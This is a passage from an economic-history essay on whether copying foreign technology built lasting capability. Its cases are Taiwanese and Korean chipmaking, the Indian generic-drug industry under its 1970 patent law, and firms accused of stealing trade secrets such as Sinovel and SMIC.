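According to Business Next, Taiwanese officials had looked into why technology transfers fail and blamed untrained staff, too little research and a lack of support afterwards. They therefore wanted to learn manufacturing thoroughly instead of just buying a finished plant. Taiwan Insight's *A Short History of Semiconductor Technology in Taiwan* (2024) reports that some of the Chinese-American engineers objected because they thought the government should create good conditions for innovation and stay out of making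 and selling chips.

ITRI signed its agreement with RCA on 5 March 1976, according to the IT History Society's *Chintay Shih*. It sent 35 to 40 people to RCA for 6 to 12 months and built a demonstration factory in Taiwan. Robert Tsao, who later ran the chipmaker UMC, told the Computer History Museum (2012) that they went to learn the "entire technology". RCA's process could draw details 7.5 microns wide (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre), while the best American factories had reached 3 microns. The same circuit would take up about six times as much silicon at 7.5 microns as at 3. But RCA's process was reliable, and according to the Taipei Times (2025), the Taiwanese planned to make chips for digital watches, which didn't need the most advanced process.

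In 1980 ITRI turned its chip operation into UMC, Taiwan's first semiconductor company. Morris Chang, who had spent 25 years at Texas Instruments, came to lead ITRI in 1985 and founded TSMC two years later. TSMC started with people and a plant from ITRI, and with technology from the Dutch company Philips, which took a stake in it. Chang's main innovation was a business model in which TSMC made only chips that other companies had designed, so it could concentrate on manufacturing and did not compete with its customers.

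RCA's process was long out of date by then, but the transfer had left a group of engineers who could run a chip factory and train others, much as Samuel Slater's former employees did in American spinning. TSMC took far longer than Samsung to reach the front, overtaking Intel in manufacturing only around 2018, more than 40 years after the RCA agreement. It's hard to say how much of that success came from the RCA transfer, because Chang and many other engineers brought experience from other American firms.

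Taiwan's chip companies soon outgrew ITRI, the institute that had created them. Asterisk's *The Institute Behind Taiwan's Chip Dominance* reports that in the early 1990s UMC's chairman objected to ITRI's work on advanced chips because the subsidy benefited the institute's newer spin-offs. Companies argued that their own research was now better than ITRI's. In 1993 the economics ministry ended the institute's guaranteed budget.

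### Three explanations

Linsu Kim divides Korean development into duplicative imitation, creative imitation and innovation. In the first stage a firm reproduces a mature foreign product, often by reverse engineering. In the second it changes the product enough to sell something of its own, and in the third it works on problems that nobody has solved. Samsung's 64K, 4M and 256M chips fit these stages fairly well. But the stages describe firms that succeeded, and a firm can stay in the first for decades, as the Soviet clone makers did.

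Linsu Kim's study of the carmaker Hyundai Motor, *Crisis construction and organizational learning*, argues that managers pushed the firm forward by deliberately creating crises, setting targets it could not yet meet so that its engineers had to learn quickly. Similarly, when Samsung's yields were low, it put researchers, engineers and production workers into one team, often under senior managers, and made them race to find the cause. Kim also argues, in *The multifaceted evolution of Korean technological capabilities* (2004), that strong patent protection would have hindered Korean firms while they were learning by reverse engineering. The Korean economist Keun Lee (2026) likewise argues that weaker protection can let latecomers build skills through imitation and small improvements.

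The economist Alice Amsden put more weight on the government. In *Asia's Next Giant* (1989), she argued that South Korea gave firms cheap credit and protection but demanded results in return, usually exports. A protected firm can sell poor products at home for years, but to export it must improve, because foreign customers can buy elsewhere. Officials can also check a firm's export sales more easily than its promises.

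S. Ran Kim accepts much of this but finds that the government did little for memory chips between 1983 and 1986, when Samsung most needed help. The government had contributed more in the 1970s, when its subsidies built up the conglomerates that could later afford the losses. The same policy left small firms without credit, which is one reason Korea had so few makers of chip equipment.

The government joined in after Samsung's early success, paying for about half of a $97 million project to develop the 4M chip. Officials had planned for the companies to work together, but Samsung refused to share what it knew, so each company worked in its own laboratory. Those that met their research targets received more subsidised credit, and those that missed them lost funding for the next project. Some of Samsung's knowledge still spread, because engineers from rival companies sat on the committees that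 judged progress. Hyundai and Goldstar gained more from the project than Samsung, which could have developed the chip without it, though more slowly.

Keun Lee's best-known argument is that latecomers should enter fields where knowledge goes out of date quickly, which he measured in *Schumpeterian Analysis of Economic Catch-up* (2013) by the age of the patents that new patents cite. In these fields, an established firm's experience loses value and a newcomer has less to catch up on. The capacity of DRAM memory chips quadrupled about every three years, according to the Computer History Museum, so each generation gave Samsung a new chance to catch up. By contrast, a new maker of jet engines has to match decades of experience with how blades fail.

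The Soviet computer industry fits Lee's argument poorly, because it copied in a field where knowledge became outdated just as quickly, yet it fell further behind. Rapid obsolescence probably helps a copier only if it can complete each generation of technology faster than the leader does.

### Working harder or working better

The average South Korean was more than seven times as rich in 1990 as in 1960, judging by figures in Sarel's *Growth in East Asia* (1995). Young's *The tyranny of numbers* (1995) attributed most of East Asia's growth to more people working, more schooling and much more investment, rather than to growing skill with technology. He estimated that from the mid-1960s to about 1990 total factor productivity grew between 2% and 3% a year in Hong Kong and Taiwan, about 1.7% in South Korea and only 0.2% in Singapore. Paul Krugman brought this research to a wide audience in *The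 Myth of Asia's Miracle* (1994). He compared Singapore with the Soviet Union of the 1950s, which also grew fast by adding labour and machines, and predicted that such growth would slow.

Hsieh (2002), in *What Explains the Industrial Revolution in East Asia?*, checked these figures using wages and the return on capital. All of a country's output becomes income for either workers or owners of capital. If *a* is the share that goes to capital, it follows that

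output growth − *a* × (capital growth) − (1 − *a*) × (labour growth) = *a* × (growth in the return on capital) + (1 − *a*) × (wage growth)

The left side is Young's measure of productivity growth and the right side is Hsieh's. With perfect data they would be equal. Suppose capital receives half of income and wages rise by 4% a year. If the return on capital stays the same, productivity is growing by 2% a year. If the return falls by 4% a year, productivity isn't growing at all. Singapore's national accounts imply so much investment that the return should have fallen steeply, but Hsieh found that it stayed constant. His estimate of productivity growth was more than 2 percentage points a year higher than the standard one for Singapore, 1 point higher for Taiwan, and about the same for South Korea and Hong Kong.

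Hsieh's correction therefore changes little for South Korea, where productivity still explains only a small part of growth. Kim and Lau's estimate is lower still. According to the table in *Economic Growth in East Asia*, technical progress supplied 14% of South Korea's growth of 8.6% a year between 1960 and 1990, or about 1.2 percentage points. The American figure, for a longer period, is about 1.5 points, so on these numbers South Korea was not gaining on the United States in technology. Hahn and Kim (2000), in *Sources of East Asian Growth*, are more favourable, finding that East Asian productivity growth was moderate by the standards of rich countries but high for a developing region.

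These studies can't show whether copying compounded at Samsung, because they cover whole economies and mostly stop around 1990. They also count a modern imported machine as capital, even if the firm bought it for its technology. But they make it hard to argue that decades of copying had made South Korea as a whole much more inventive by around 1990.

Signs of Korean invention came later. Choi, in *Korean Innovation Model, Revisited*, reports that Koreans received 219 American patents in 1990 and 6,295 in 2007, when only three countries received more. South Korea's research spending rose from 0.56% of national output in 1980 to 1.72% in 1990 and 3.37% in 2008. Industry's share of that spending rose from 36% in 1980 to 81% in 1990. Firms that had learned by copying were now paying for their own research, although any country that grew so much richer would probably have done more research.

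### Two carmakers with the same teacher

Few countries that started by imitating went on to innovate in the twentieth century, as a review of Linsu Kim's book, *On Imitation to Innovation*, points out. Scholars usually credit the successes to good schools, competition in export markets, subsidies tied to results and access to Western customers. Malaysia is a partial test of this explanation. It was about as rich per person as South Korea in 1980, and from the early 1980s its government openly took Japan and South Korea as models. Page's *The East Asian Miracle* counts it among the eight Asian economies that did best between 1965 and 1990.

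South Korea and Malaysia both wanted a car industry, and both learned from Mitsubishi of Japan. Hyundai Motor, a South Korean company, put Mitsubishi engines in its first cars of the 1970s. It introduced its own engine in 1991, and by the mid-2000s it was supplying the basic design of an engine that Mitsubishi also used. Proton, Malaysia's national carmaker, began in 1985 with a modified Mitsubishi and did not have its own engine until 2004. In 2017 the Chinese company Geely bought almost half of Proton, which then started selling Geely's models under its own name.

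Proton was generously protected at home and could survive without exporting much, whereas Hyundai had to sell abroad and compete with other Korean carmakers. This fits Amsden's view that support works when firms must earn it. Access to Western customers doesn't explain the difference between the two firms, because Proton sold cars in Britain from 1989. Malaysia also exported large quantities of electronics, but mostly from foreign-owned factories, so exporting did not by itself teach local firms to design.

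Malaysia also had fewer engineers and less than half of South Korea's population, so the comparison can't separate the effect of export pressure from that of schooling or a larger home market. Schooling alone was evidently not enough, since the Soviet Union and East Germany had many trained engineers but their computer industries stayed behind.

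## Indian medicines: what copying built and what it did not

From 1972 to the end of 2004, Indian companies could legally make and sell medicines that foreign companies had invented and patented elsewhere. India became one of the world's main suppliers of generic medicines, which are copies sold without the inventor's brand. But Indian companies have discovered few new medicines, and they buy many of their ingredients from China.

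### A patent on the method only

The law behind this was India's Patents Act of 1970, which took effect in April 1972. WIPO's *The Patents Act, 1970* (1970) shows that the law allowed no patent on a medicine itself, only on a method of making it, and that each patent could cover only one method. These patents lasted five years from grant or seven years from their official date, whichever was shorter, compared with 14 years for most other inventions. A company with a different method could sell the same drug at once, without the kind of licence that American firms had needed to use German chemical patents after the First World War.

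Under the colonial law, an inventor could patent a medicine for 16 years and supply India entirely through imports. *Policy and Technology Co-evolution in the Indian Pharmaceutical Industry* (Chaturvedi, 2005) reports that foreign companies held 99% of the drug patents in India between 1947 and 1957. Some would not sell their newest drugs there. Indian companies introduced two of these, the antibiotic ampicillin and the heart drug propranolol, soon after the new Act came in.

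A copier could usually find a drug's chemical structure in the patent or in a journal, often with one way of making it. To find another way, a chemist works backwards from the finished molecule, picking a bond that could be made last and working out which two simpler pieces it would join. The chemist repeats this for each piece until all of them are chemicals that can be bought, and can find different routes by choosing different bonds.

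The painkiller paracetamol, an old drug with no patent left to avoid, shows how this works. Its molecule has a ring of carbon atoms joined to a nitrogen atom, which is joined to a small group called acetyl. The usual route puts the nitrogen on the ring first and then adds the acetyl group. Another route attaches the acetyl group directly to the ring, then inserts a nitrogen atom between them. Both routes produce the same molecule.

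The chemist then has to make each step work in the laboratory, check the product for impurities and scale up the process, since a reaction that is safe in a flask can overheat in a tank. Small improvements in each step multiply over a long route. If each of seven steps converts 80% of the material, only 21% reaches the end. At 90% a step, 48% does, which more than doubles the medicine made from the same starting material.

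In *Exploitative and Explorative Learning as a Response to the TRIPS Agreement*, Kale and Wield (2006) describe a difficult case at a company they call Alpha, whose history fits that of Ranbaxy, then India's largest drug maker. In 1988 Alpha began looking for its own route to the antibiotic cefaclor. The foreign company that owned the drug had filed more than 70 patents on improvements to its production. Alpha spent three years and nearly $2 million on a seven-stage process, and became the only other manufacturer of cefaclor. In 1992 the two companies formed a joint venture to make the drug.

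Indian law may have pushed copiers to invent, unlike the Soviet decision to clone IBM's computers, but exporting probably pushed them at least as much. Kale and Wield describe the first stage of Indian copying as reproducing the existing manufacturing process with technology available in India. A new drug takes 10 to 15 years to get from discovery to sale, so a seven-year process patent may often have expired before the drug reached India. According to Chaturvedi, the more ambitious firms began in the late 1980s to create manufacturing routes that infringed nobody's patents, with the large generic markets of rich countries in mind.

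### Who gained the market

Indian companies held between about 20% (Pharmaceutical Executive) and 32% of their home drug market in 1970, depending on the estimate, and over 70% by 2004. The ten largest sellers included two Indian companies in 1971 and six in 1996, according to the Deccan Herald. Prices also fell. In the 1960s a US Senate committee found that Indian drug prices were among the highest in the world. Chaudhuri (2011), in *Multinationals and Monopolies*, writes that after 1972 Indian companies introduced the latest drugs at a fraction of international prices.

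The patent law was one of several causes. The government also controlled prices directly, and from 1979 its controls covered 347 drugs and about 90% of the industry. It restricted foreign ownership and let foreign companies sell finished medicines only if they also made specified amounts of the active ingredients.

India also had foreign help in learning to make drugs. The government had set up two state drug companies, Hindustan Antibiotics in 1954 with support from the United Nations, and Indian Drugs and Pharmaceuticals (IDPL) in 1961 with Soviet machinery and experts. Chaturvedi cites a survey of 200 Indian drug companies, a third of which had founders who once worked at IDPL. One former IDPL employee started Dr. Reddy's, now among the country's largest drug companies. IDPL seems to have spread skills much as Samuel Slater's mills did.

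Brazil's experience suggests that weak patents alone would not have been enough. From around 1970 until the 1990s, Brazil granted no patents on medicines or on methods of making them, a more permissive policy than India's, yet foreign companies kept most of its medicine market.

### HIV treatment for a dollar a day

In February 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a combination of three HIV drugs for $350 per patient per year to Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical charity, and for $600 to governments. The same combination cost about $10,400 in the United States, according to MSF's *AIDS Triple Therapy for Less than $1 a Day* (2001). The gap was smaller in poor countries, where the patent holders were already offering discounts. The International Herald Tribune reported that Cipla's price for African governments was about $400 below the patent holders' price, which would put the patent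 holders' price at about $1,000.

By December 2003 Cipla was offering the treatment as a single pill for $140 a year, half its previous price, according to Dawn's *Cost of Aids drug slashed in India* (2003). Waning, Diedrichsen and Moon (2010), in *A lifeline to treatment*, examined 17,646 donor-funded purchases in 115 countries. From 2006 Indian companies supplied more than 80% of the volume each year. The Indian price of the most common treatment fell to $74 a year by 2008. Waning and her colleagues credit the drop mainly to competition between generic makers, along with pressure from activists and governments.

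Indian companies improved on the three drugs by combining them in a single pill, although they had not discovered any of them. Different companies owned the drugs, so none of those companies could easily sell the combination alone, but an Indian company could make all three. By the end of 2009, American regulators and the World Health Organization had approved 57 such combination tablets for adults from Indian generic makers and eight from all other manufacturers.

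### From Indian pharmacies to American ones

To get approval to sell a generic in the United States, a company has to show that its version contains the same active ingredient and delivers it to the body in the same way, and that its factory meets American standards. Between 1995 and 2003, Alpha applied for 127 of these approvals and received 81. By 2003 it was among the ten largest generic companies in the American market, and 76% of its sales came from abroad.

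Manufacturing quality can be worse than approvals suggest. In 2013 Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to selling adulterated drugs made at two Indian factories and to making false statements to the regulator. The company paid $500 million.

India began allowing patents on medicines themselves again on 1 January 2005, as it had agreed to do when it joined the World Trade Organization. This tested whether its industry could grow without the freedom to copy every new drug. Italy's industry had failed a similar test. Italy began allowing patents on medicines in 1978, and Kale and Wield report that its trade surplus in medicines of $41 million in 1979 had become a deficit of $827 million by 1988.

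India's medicine exports kept growing, from $1.9 billion in the financial year 2000–01 to $31.1 billion in 2025–26, or about 12% a year before adjusting for inflation, according to Business Today's *Pharma*. But the new patents tested the industry less than this growth suggests, because Indian companies could still copy any drug first patented before 1995. Chaudhuri found that drugs eligible for the new patents made up only 1.2% of the Indian market in 2010. Many large American patents were also expiring, which opened new markets for generics.

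NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy institute, estimates that India now meets nearly 40% of American demand for generics, a quarter of British demand and half of African demand (reported in Gupta, 2026, *Pharmacy Of The World, But Still Dependent On China*). Yet India has only 2.5% of the world's pharmaceutical exports by value, because generics are cheap.

Indian companies went from copying processes to devising their own, and then won customers in countries that gave them no protection, which is strong evidence that their manufacturing skill compounded. The evidence that the patent law caused this is weaker, because state companies, price controls and limits on foreign firms arrived around the same time. Foreign companies have also regained some of the Indian market. Chaudhuri reports that their share rose from under 20% in March 2008 to 28% in December 2010, mostly because they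 bought Indian companies. The Japanese company Daiichi Sankyo took over Ranbaxy in 2008, although an Indian rival, Sun Pharma, later bought it.

### Few new medicines

Chaturvedi lists 16 new drugs developed in India between 1921 and 1997. Most came from government laboratories, and two came from the Indian branch of the Swiss company Ciba-Geigy. None came from a private Indian company. She explains that before the 1990s there was "no reward for innovation and no penalty for imitation".

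Her explanation is incomplete, because an Indian company that discovered a drug could always have patented it in the United States, where most of the money was. The companies also lacked the skills to discover drugs. They were good at making known molecules, but discovering a drug means finding out which molecule will help a patient, which takes biologists, animal studies and years of clinical trials. Kale, Little and Hinton found in *Developing the knowledge creation capability for innovation* that Indian companies gained these skills mainly by hiring people who already had them.

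Private research on new drugs began in earnest in the 1990s, as the new patent rules approached. Alpha increased its research staff from 325 in 1994–95 to 919 in 2003–04 and paid for the work from its sales of generics. Its first success, in 1999, was a once-a-day version of an existing antibiotic, which it licensed to a foreign company for $10 million. Dr. Reddy's was the first Indian company to discover a new molecule and license it abroad, but none of the diabetes drugs it licensed to Novo Nordisk of Denmark reached the market.

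By early 2025 private Indian companies, or companies they partly owned, had discovered at least six new molecules that regulators had approved as medicines:

| Molecule | Company | Use | First approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saroglitazar | Zydus | blood fats in diabetes | India, 2013 |
| Levonadifloxacin | Wockhardt | skin infections | India, 2020 |
| Umbralisib | Rhizen, part-owned by Alembic | lymphoma | US, 2021 (withdrawn 2022) |
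| Desidustat | Zydus | anaemia in kidney disease | India, 2022 |
| Enmetazobactam | Orchid | urinary infections, with an older antibiotic | US, 2024 |
| Nafithromycin | Wockhardt | pneumonia | India, 2025 |

The count depends on what qualifies as new. Levonadifloxacin is a refined form of an older Japanese antibiotic. The table leaves out arterolane, a malaria drug that Ranbaxy brought to market in 2012, because an international group led by American academics discovered it. It also leaves out vaccines, antibodies and cell therapies. A broader count might double the total, but the United States approved 50 new drugs in 2024 alone.

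Foreign companies have started to pay much more for Indian research. In 2018 the American company AbbVie paid India's Lupin $30 million upfront for a cancer drug. In July 2025 it agreed to pay $700 million upfront for ISB 2001, an antibody against the blood cancer multiple myeloma, with up to $1.225 billion more if the drug succeeds. The seller, Ichnos Glenmark Innovation, belongs to the Indian generics company Glenmark. The drug was still in the first stage of human trials, and most drugs at that stage eventually fail. Glenmark had also done much of its antibody research in Switzerland, so the deal is better evidence of what an Indian company can finance than of what its chemists learned by copying.

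Copying probably raised Indian companies' rate of invention, since that rate was already near zero in 1970 and revenue from generics later paid for their research. But the first drug in the table came 41 years after the Act took effect. By then India had also become richer, opened its economy and restored patents on medicines, any of which could explain some of the increase.

### Ingredients from China

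A medicine's active ingredient is the part that treats the disease. Factories make it from simpler chemicals called intermediates and starting materials. In 2024–25 India imported $4.35 billion of active ingredients and intermediates, about 74% of it from China. China's share was 68% in 2020–21, according to the Financial Express article *India’s API self-reliance is still a long haul*.

Other measures differ widely. The Financial Express says that Indian factories have the capacity to meet about 70% of domestic demand for active ingredients, while industry estimates in Business Today say that Indian companies import 70 to 80% of the ones they use. The first figure suggests lower imports and is easier to reconcile with official trade data, which show India exporting slightly more active ingredients than it imports. But a company that makes an ingredient in India may still buy the starting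 materials from China, and the national totals don't show this.

India's dependence on China is clearest for antibiotics. Makers of amoxicillin and similar drugs grow a mould that produces penicillin, cut it down to a core called 6-APA, and attach new chemical groups to that core. In 2024–25 China supplied nearly 96% of India's 6-APA imports, about 98% of its erythromycin imports, and all the imported intermediates for the tuberculosis drug rifampicin, according to NDTV Profit's *Despite PLI Push, India Sources Over 70% Key Pharma Inputs From China*.

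India knew how to make these products, since its state factory had started making penicillin in 1954. But Chinese factories grew larger and had cheaper power and government support, and their ingredients now typically cost 35 to 40% less than Indian ones. In 1994 the Indian government removed its limits on using imported ingredients. Companies competing to sell the cheapest medicines then bought from the cheapest supplier, and some Indian producers were no longer viable.

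So copying did not directly cause this dependence, although it helped to create an industry that competes mainly on price. It is unclear how much the dependence is still growing. NITI Aayog says that China's share of India's imports of active ingredients is slightly lower than in 2010, so most of the increase probably came earlier. But China's share is still rising for some antibiotics, and its share of India's penicillin imports went from 77% to 93% in a single year.

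In 2020 the government began offering subsidies to companies that make important ingredients in India. By December 2025 companies had opened 38 of the 48 approved plants and invested 48 billion rupees (about $550 million). The government had paid out only about $6 million in subsidies. It estimates that the plants had replaced imports worth 21.9 billion rupees since the scheme began, which is under 6% of what India imported in 2025–26 alone.

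Even that estimate is probably too high. It equals the plants' total sales minus their exports, so it counts every sale within India as replacing an import, when some may have replaced another Indian company's sales. Most of the plants are new, and their sales should grow. But they have to compete with cheaper Chinese ingredients, and some will need Chinese starting materials to do it.

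## Companies that gained from stolen trade secrets: how they fared later

Indian drug makers could copy openly because the law allowed it. A company that steals a trade secret (confidential information that gives its owner an advantage over competitors) has good reason to hide the theft. Passman (2014), whose organisation works with companies on protecting such secrets, told the US Senate that companies often don't know when someone has stolen from them. Those that do know often keep quiet to protect their reputations.

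The known cases are mostly those that reached a court, and they are not typical. An owner is more likely to sue a thief that has grown large enough to take its customers, so the court cases probably include too many successes. But a thief that sells only in its own country is harder to catch and sue, so the cases may also include too few companies that grew in a protected home market. A company that loses in court also has to pay damages and may lose foreign customers, so if it later does badly, the lawsuit may be the reason.

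A legal result doesn't always establish whether a company stole trade secrets. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, so an acquittal means only that prosecutors didn't meet that standard. An American civil jury just has to find the theft more likely than not. A company may settle because it stole the secrets or because it wants to stop paying lawyers.

| Company | What it allegedly took | Legal result | Penalty or payment | About ten years later |
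|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinovel (China) | AMSC's wind turbine software, 2011 | Convicted, 2018 | $1.5 million fine, $57.5 million to AMSC | Lost its stock exchange listing |
| SMIC (China) | TSMC's chip-making processes, early 2000s | Jury verdict for TSMC, then settlement, 2009 | $200 million and shares, after an earlier $175 million settlement | China's largest contract chipmaker, years behind TSMC |
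| Kolon (South Korea) | DuPont's methods for making Kevlar fibre, 2000s | Pleaded guilty, 2015 | $85 million fine, $275 million to DuPont | One of the main makers of this kind of fibre |
| POSCO (South Korea) | Nippon Steel's methods for making electrical steel | Settled, 2015 | ¥30 billion (about $250 million) | Still among the largest steelmakers |
| Hytera (China) | Motorola's two-way radio designs and code, 2008 | Jury verdict for Motorola, 2020; pleaded guilty, 2025 | $765 million in damages, later reduced | A leading radio maker, since hurt by lawsuits and US restrictions |
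| Huawei (China) | Cisco's router software and manuals | Cisco dropped its claim, 2004 | None disclosed | About the largest maker of telecoms equipment |
| Fujian Jinhua (China) | Micron's memory chip designs, 2016 | Acquitted, 2024 | None | Never became a major producer |
| CXMT (China) | Samsung's memory chip processes | Korean court convicted a former Samsung manager, 2025; no finding against CXMT | None | China's leading memory chipmaker |

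Most of these companies were doing substantial business ten years later, but that is weak evidence of how much the secrets helped them. POSCO was already one of the world's largest steelmakers when Nippon Steel sued it over electrical steel, which is a small part of its output. Huawei agreed to change the software and manuals that Cisco complained about and kept growing, so by then it evidently did not depend on the disputed material.

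Jinhua, the only company that a court acquitted, fared about as badly as any. In October 2018, more than five years before the acquittal, the US government stopped American firms from selling it equipment. (Its Taiwanese partner UMC pleaded guilty to trade secret theft in 2020.) Jinhua had money from its provincial government and a large home market for memory chips, but it could not equip its factory properly without American machines.

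### Sinovel and the turbine software

A wind turbine's power rises and falls with the wind, so software has to regulate the electricity before it enters the grid. Sinovel bought this software, along with electrical equipment, from the American company AMSC. By March 2011, Sinovel had contracts to buy more than $800 million of AMSC's products and services.

Sinovel then persuaded Dejan Karabasevic, who ran automation engineering at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary, to join Sinovel and bring the software with him. According to the US Department of Justice's *Court Imposes Maximum Fine on Sinovel Wind Group for Theft of Trade Secrets*, he secretly downloaded the source code on 7 March 2011 from a company computer in Wisconsin. Programmers can read and change source code, so Sinovel could adapt it to its own turbines. It wanted to equip new turbines and upgrade old ones without paying AMSC. Sinovel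 might never have faced an American jury if it had used the code only in China, but it also installed the software in several turbines in Massachusetts, and the American builders of those turbines helped investigators prove the theft.

Sinovel told the court that it had ended the relationship because AMSC broke its contract, and that nobody had shown Karabasevic took the code without permission, according to WGBH's *It Was a Company With a Lot of Promise* (2018). The jury convicted Sinovel in January 2018. The fine, the settlement with AMSC and $850,000 for other victims came to just under $60 million, or about 7% of the value of the contracts Sinovel had abandoned. Sinovel did not save all of the other 93%, because it still needed equipment from elsewhere, but the theft may well have been profitable even after the penalty.

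However, Sinovel was already near its peak when it took the code. In 2011, five years after its founding, it was the world's second-largest turbine maker, with 11% of the global market, according to Recharge, a renewable energy news service. It lost $550.7 million in 2013 and slid to seventh place in China, Recharge reports. It made a profit in 2014, its first in three years, but in 2015 turbine sales fell and maintenance costs rose. In April 2020 the Shanghai stock exchange decided to delist Sinovel because its shares had closed below one yuan for 20 consecutive trading days, according to a Sinovel filing.

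The punishment came too late to explain this decline. Sinovel's loss in 2013 alone was nine times what it paid in 2018. Most of its problems were in parts of the business that AMSC's software could not fix. In October 2011 an accident at its plant in Gansu killed five people, and Caixin's *Boom, then Blowdown for Wind Energy's Sinovel* (2011) reports that some blamed the company's rapid growth. *Wind Giant Sinovel Pays Aggrieved Investors $363,000* (Han, 2018) describes how the company also had to compensate investors over a financial fraud.

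Many of its Chinese rivals had similar trouble without taking AMSC's code. China Daily (2013) quotes a complaint that many Chinese firms had bought technical drawings to start production quickly, then made turbines far below international standards. The resulting competition pushed the price of a typical turbine down 37%, from 6,000 yuan per kilowatt in 2008 to 3,800 in September 2012. Another Chinese manufacturer, Xiangdian Wind Energy, began to decline in 2015 and dropped out of the country's top ten after 2020. According to Yicai Global, the company blamed its misjudgement of the market and poor quality control of the parts it bought.

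Sinovel would therefore probably have declined even without the theft. Using AMSC's source code made Sinovel less dependent on one foreign supplier, but the company also lost the help of the engineers who wrote it. There is no sign that the code helped Sinovel design better turbines.

### SMIC and TSMC's chip processes

SMIC was founded in Shanghai in 2000. Like TSMC, it is a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by other companies. It hired many former TSMC employees. TSMC sued, and in 2005 SMIC agreed to pay $175 million. The next year TSMC sued again in California, claiming that SMIC was still using its trade secrets.

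TSMC accused SMIC of copying its documents "typographical error for typographical error", according to LexisNexis' *TSMC v. SMIC*. The dispute concerned chipmaking processes of 130 nanometres and smaller. In November 2009 the jury found for TSMC on 61 of its 65 trade secret claims. TSMC was asking for about $1 billion, Taiwan Today (2009) reported, but they settled within a week. SMIC also dropped its appeal against a Beijing court's decision in TSMC's favour, according to TSMC (2009).

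The new settlement cancelled about $40 million that SMIC still owed under the old one, according to Design & Reuse's *SMIC Settles All Pending Lawsuits with TSMC* (2009). SMIC had therefore already paid about $135 million, and it now owed another $200 million in cash. It also gave TSMC shares and warrants (rights to buy more shares) worth about $90 million, by an estimate in CNIPA's *Chip Makers Reach Another Court Settlement*. In total, using TSMC's technology cost SMIC about $425 million, a lot for a company of its size, but SMIC stayed in business.

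SMIC kept acquiring newer technology by other means. In 2007 it licensed a 45-nanometre process from IBM, much as Samsung had licensed its first memory chips. In 2017 it hired Liang Mong-song, a former research director at TSMC who had since worked for Samsung, as joint chief executive, and two years later it was producing 14-nanometre chips. (These numbers are now names for generations of technology and no longer measure any part of the chip.)

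SMIC now makes 7-nanometre-class chips for Huawei's AI processors and has a 5-nanometre-class process called N+3, according to *SMIC, fason çip üretiminde TSMC ve Samsung’un ardından üçüncü sırada* (2026), a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeni Akit. TSMC started producing 5-nanometre chips in 2020 and has since introduced two newer generations. SMIC is thus about five years behind TSMC in the chips it can make, and further behind in making them cheaply. Its advanced processes yield few working chips per batch, and most of its output is still 28-nanometre or older.

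SMIC also still depends on foreign machines. American pressure has kept it from buying ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so it relies on the older deep ultraviolet kind. Chinese buyers together accounted for 23% of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). That comes to about $2.2 billion.

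A Chinese equipment maker claims its machines have processed more than 10 million wafers (the silicon discs that chips are made on) at leading Chinese factories, according to Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles* (2026). These machines are "dry" and print coarser patterns than the immersion machines SMIC needs for its best chips.

### The secret, the state and the home market

When a company has stolen a secret, received government money and sold to protected customers, any of the three may explain its success. SMIC did all three, and the government money is the easiest to measure. According to UDN's *中芯國際業績亮眼 童振源：8年認列政府補助27.2億美元* (2026), Tung Chen-yuan, Taiwan's representative in Singapore, calculated that the subsidies in SMIC's annual reports for 2018 to 2025 totaled $2.72 billion. That equals 49% of its operating profit over those years. Without the subsidies, SMIC would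 have made an operating loss in four of the eight years.

Besides the subsidies, tax breaks saved SMIC $220 million in 2025, and outside investors, mainly national and local government funds, put $1.92 billion into the subsidiaries that run its main new factories. Tung represents TSMC's home country and may want to play down SMIC's success, but he also points out that SMIC would have made about $637 million in operating profit in 2025 without the subsidies.

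American export controls were meant to hold SMIC back, but by restricting sales of advanced chips to China they have also given it customers. Chinese designers of AI chips can no longer use TSMC's or Samsung's best processes, and SMIC is the only Chinese foundry that mass-produces 7-nanometre-class chips. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (2026) says these customers "have no other choice". In 2023, SMIC used only about 75% of its capacity and its profit fell by more than 60%. By the third quarter of 2026, it was using 97% of its capacity and selling 91% of its output in China.

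Hua Hong, China's second-largest foundry, was not part of the TSMC lawsuit, so its growth roughly shows how much market demand alone can raise a foundry's revenue. In the second quarter of 2026 its revenue was 27% higher than a year earlier, compared with 36% for SMIC. Strong demand therefore probably explains most of SMIC's recent growth. SMIC's share of the world market has stayed between 5% and 6% since 2022, so it has grown about as fast as the industry.

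Sinovel also had state backing and a protected market, so these do not guarantee success. A state-owned company provided its first capital, and by 2010 Chinese firms had about 90% of the Chinese turbine market. Oh (2015) argues in *How China Outsmarts the WTO* that Chinese policy in such industries favoured quantity over quality and led to overcapacity. The policy kept out foreign firms but did not protect Sinovel from dozens of Chinese competitors, whereas SMIC has no Chinese competitor for its most advanced chips.

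Good timing also contributed to CXMT's success. The company expected a profit of at least 131 billion yuan (about $20 billion) for the first nine months of 2026, after a loss of 5.28 billion yuan in the same period of 2025. According to Global Times' *China’s semiconductor companies report strong earnings in first 9 months* (2026), CXMT mainly credited demand for AI computing and a worldwide shortage that sharply raised memory prices. The Samsung processes it allegedly received years earlier cannot explain such a sudden change, but if the Korean allegations are right, they might help explain why CXMT had working factories when the shortage came. Unlike Jinhua, CXMT could also keep buying foreign machines after 2018.

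TSMC's secrets were probably most useful to SMIC in its first few years, when it needed a working process to win customers. By 2007 SMIC could license a much newer process from IBM, so the direct benefit may have lasted only about five years. Practising on TSMC's process may also have helped SMIC's engineers use IBM's, but many of them had learned the work at TSMC, and SMIC could have hired them without taking any documents.

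### Studies of many thefts

No published study seems to have tracked the later sales, patents or survival of a large group of companies that gained from stolen trade secrets. The closest is Kao and Tadepalli's *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (2026), which collected 164 publicly known attempts to steal business secrets, mostly from American companies, and attributed 129 to China. In 126 cases the information reached the intended recipient, but this doesn't show that the recipient profited from it.

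Kao and Tadepalli could connect only 27 cases to a suspected company that was publicly traded. In others, an employee planned to start a business, or the thief worked for a university or a government agency. In such cases it is hard to tell which company benefited, as with the hacking of the C919's engine suppliers. Kao and Tadepalli decided the data were too poor to measure what the suspected companies gained, so they looked at China's exports instead.

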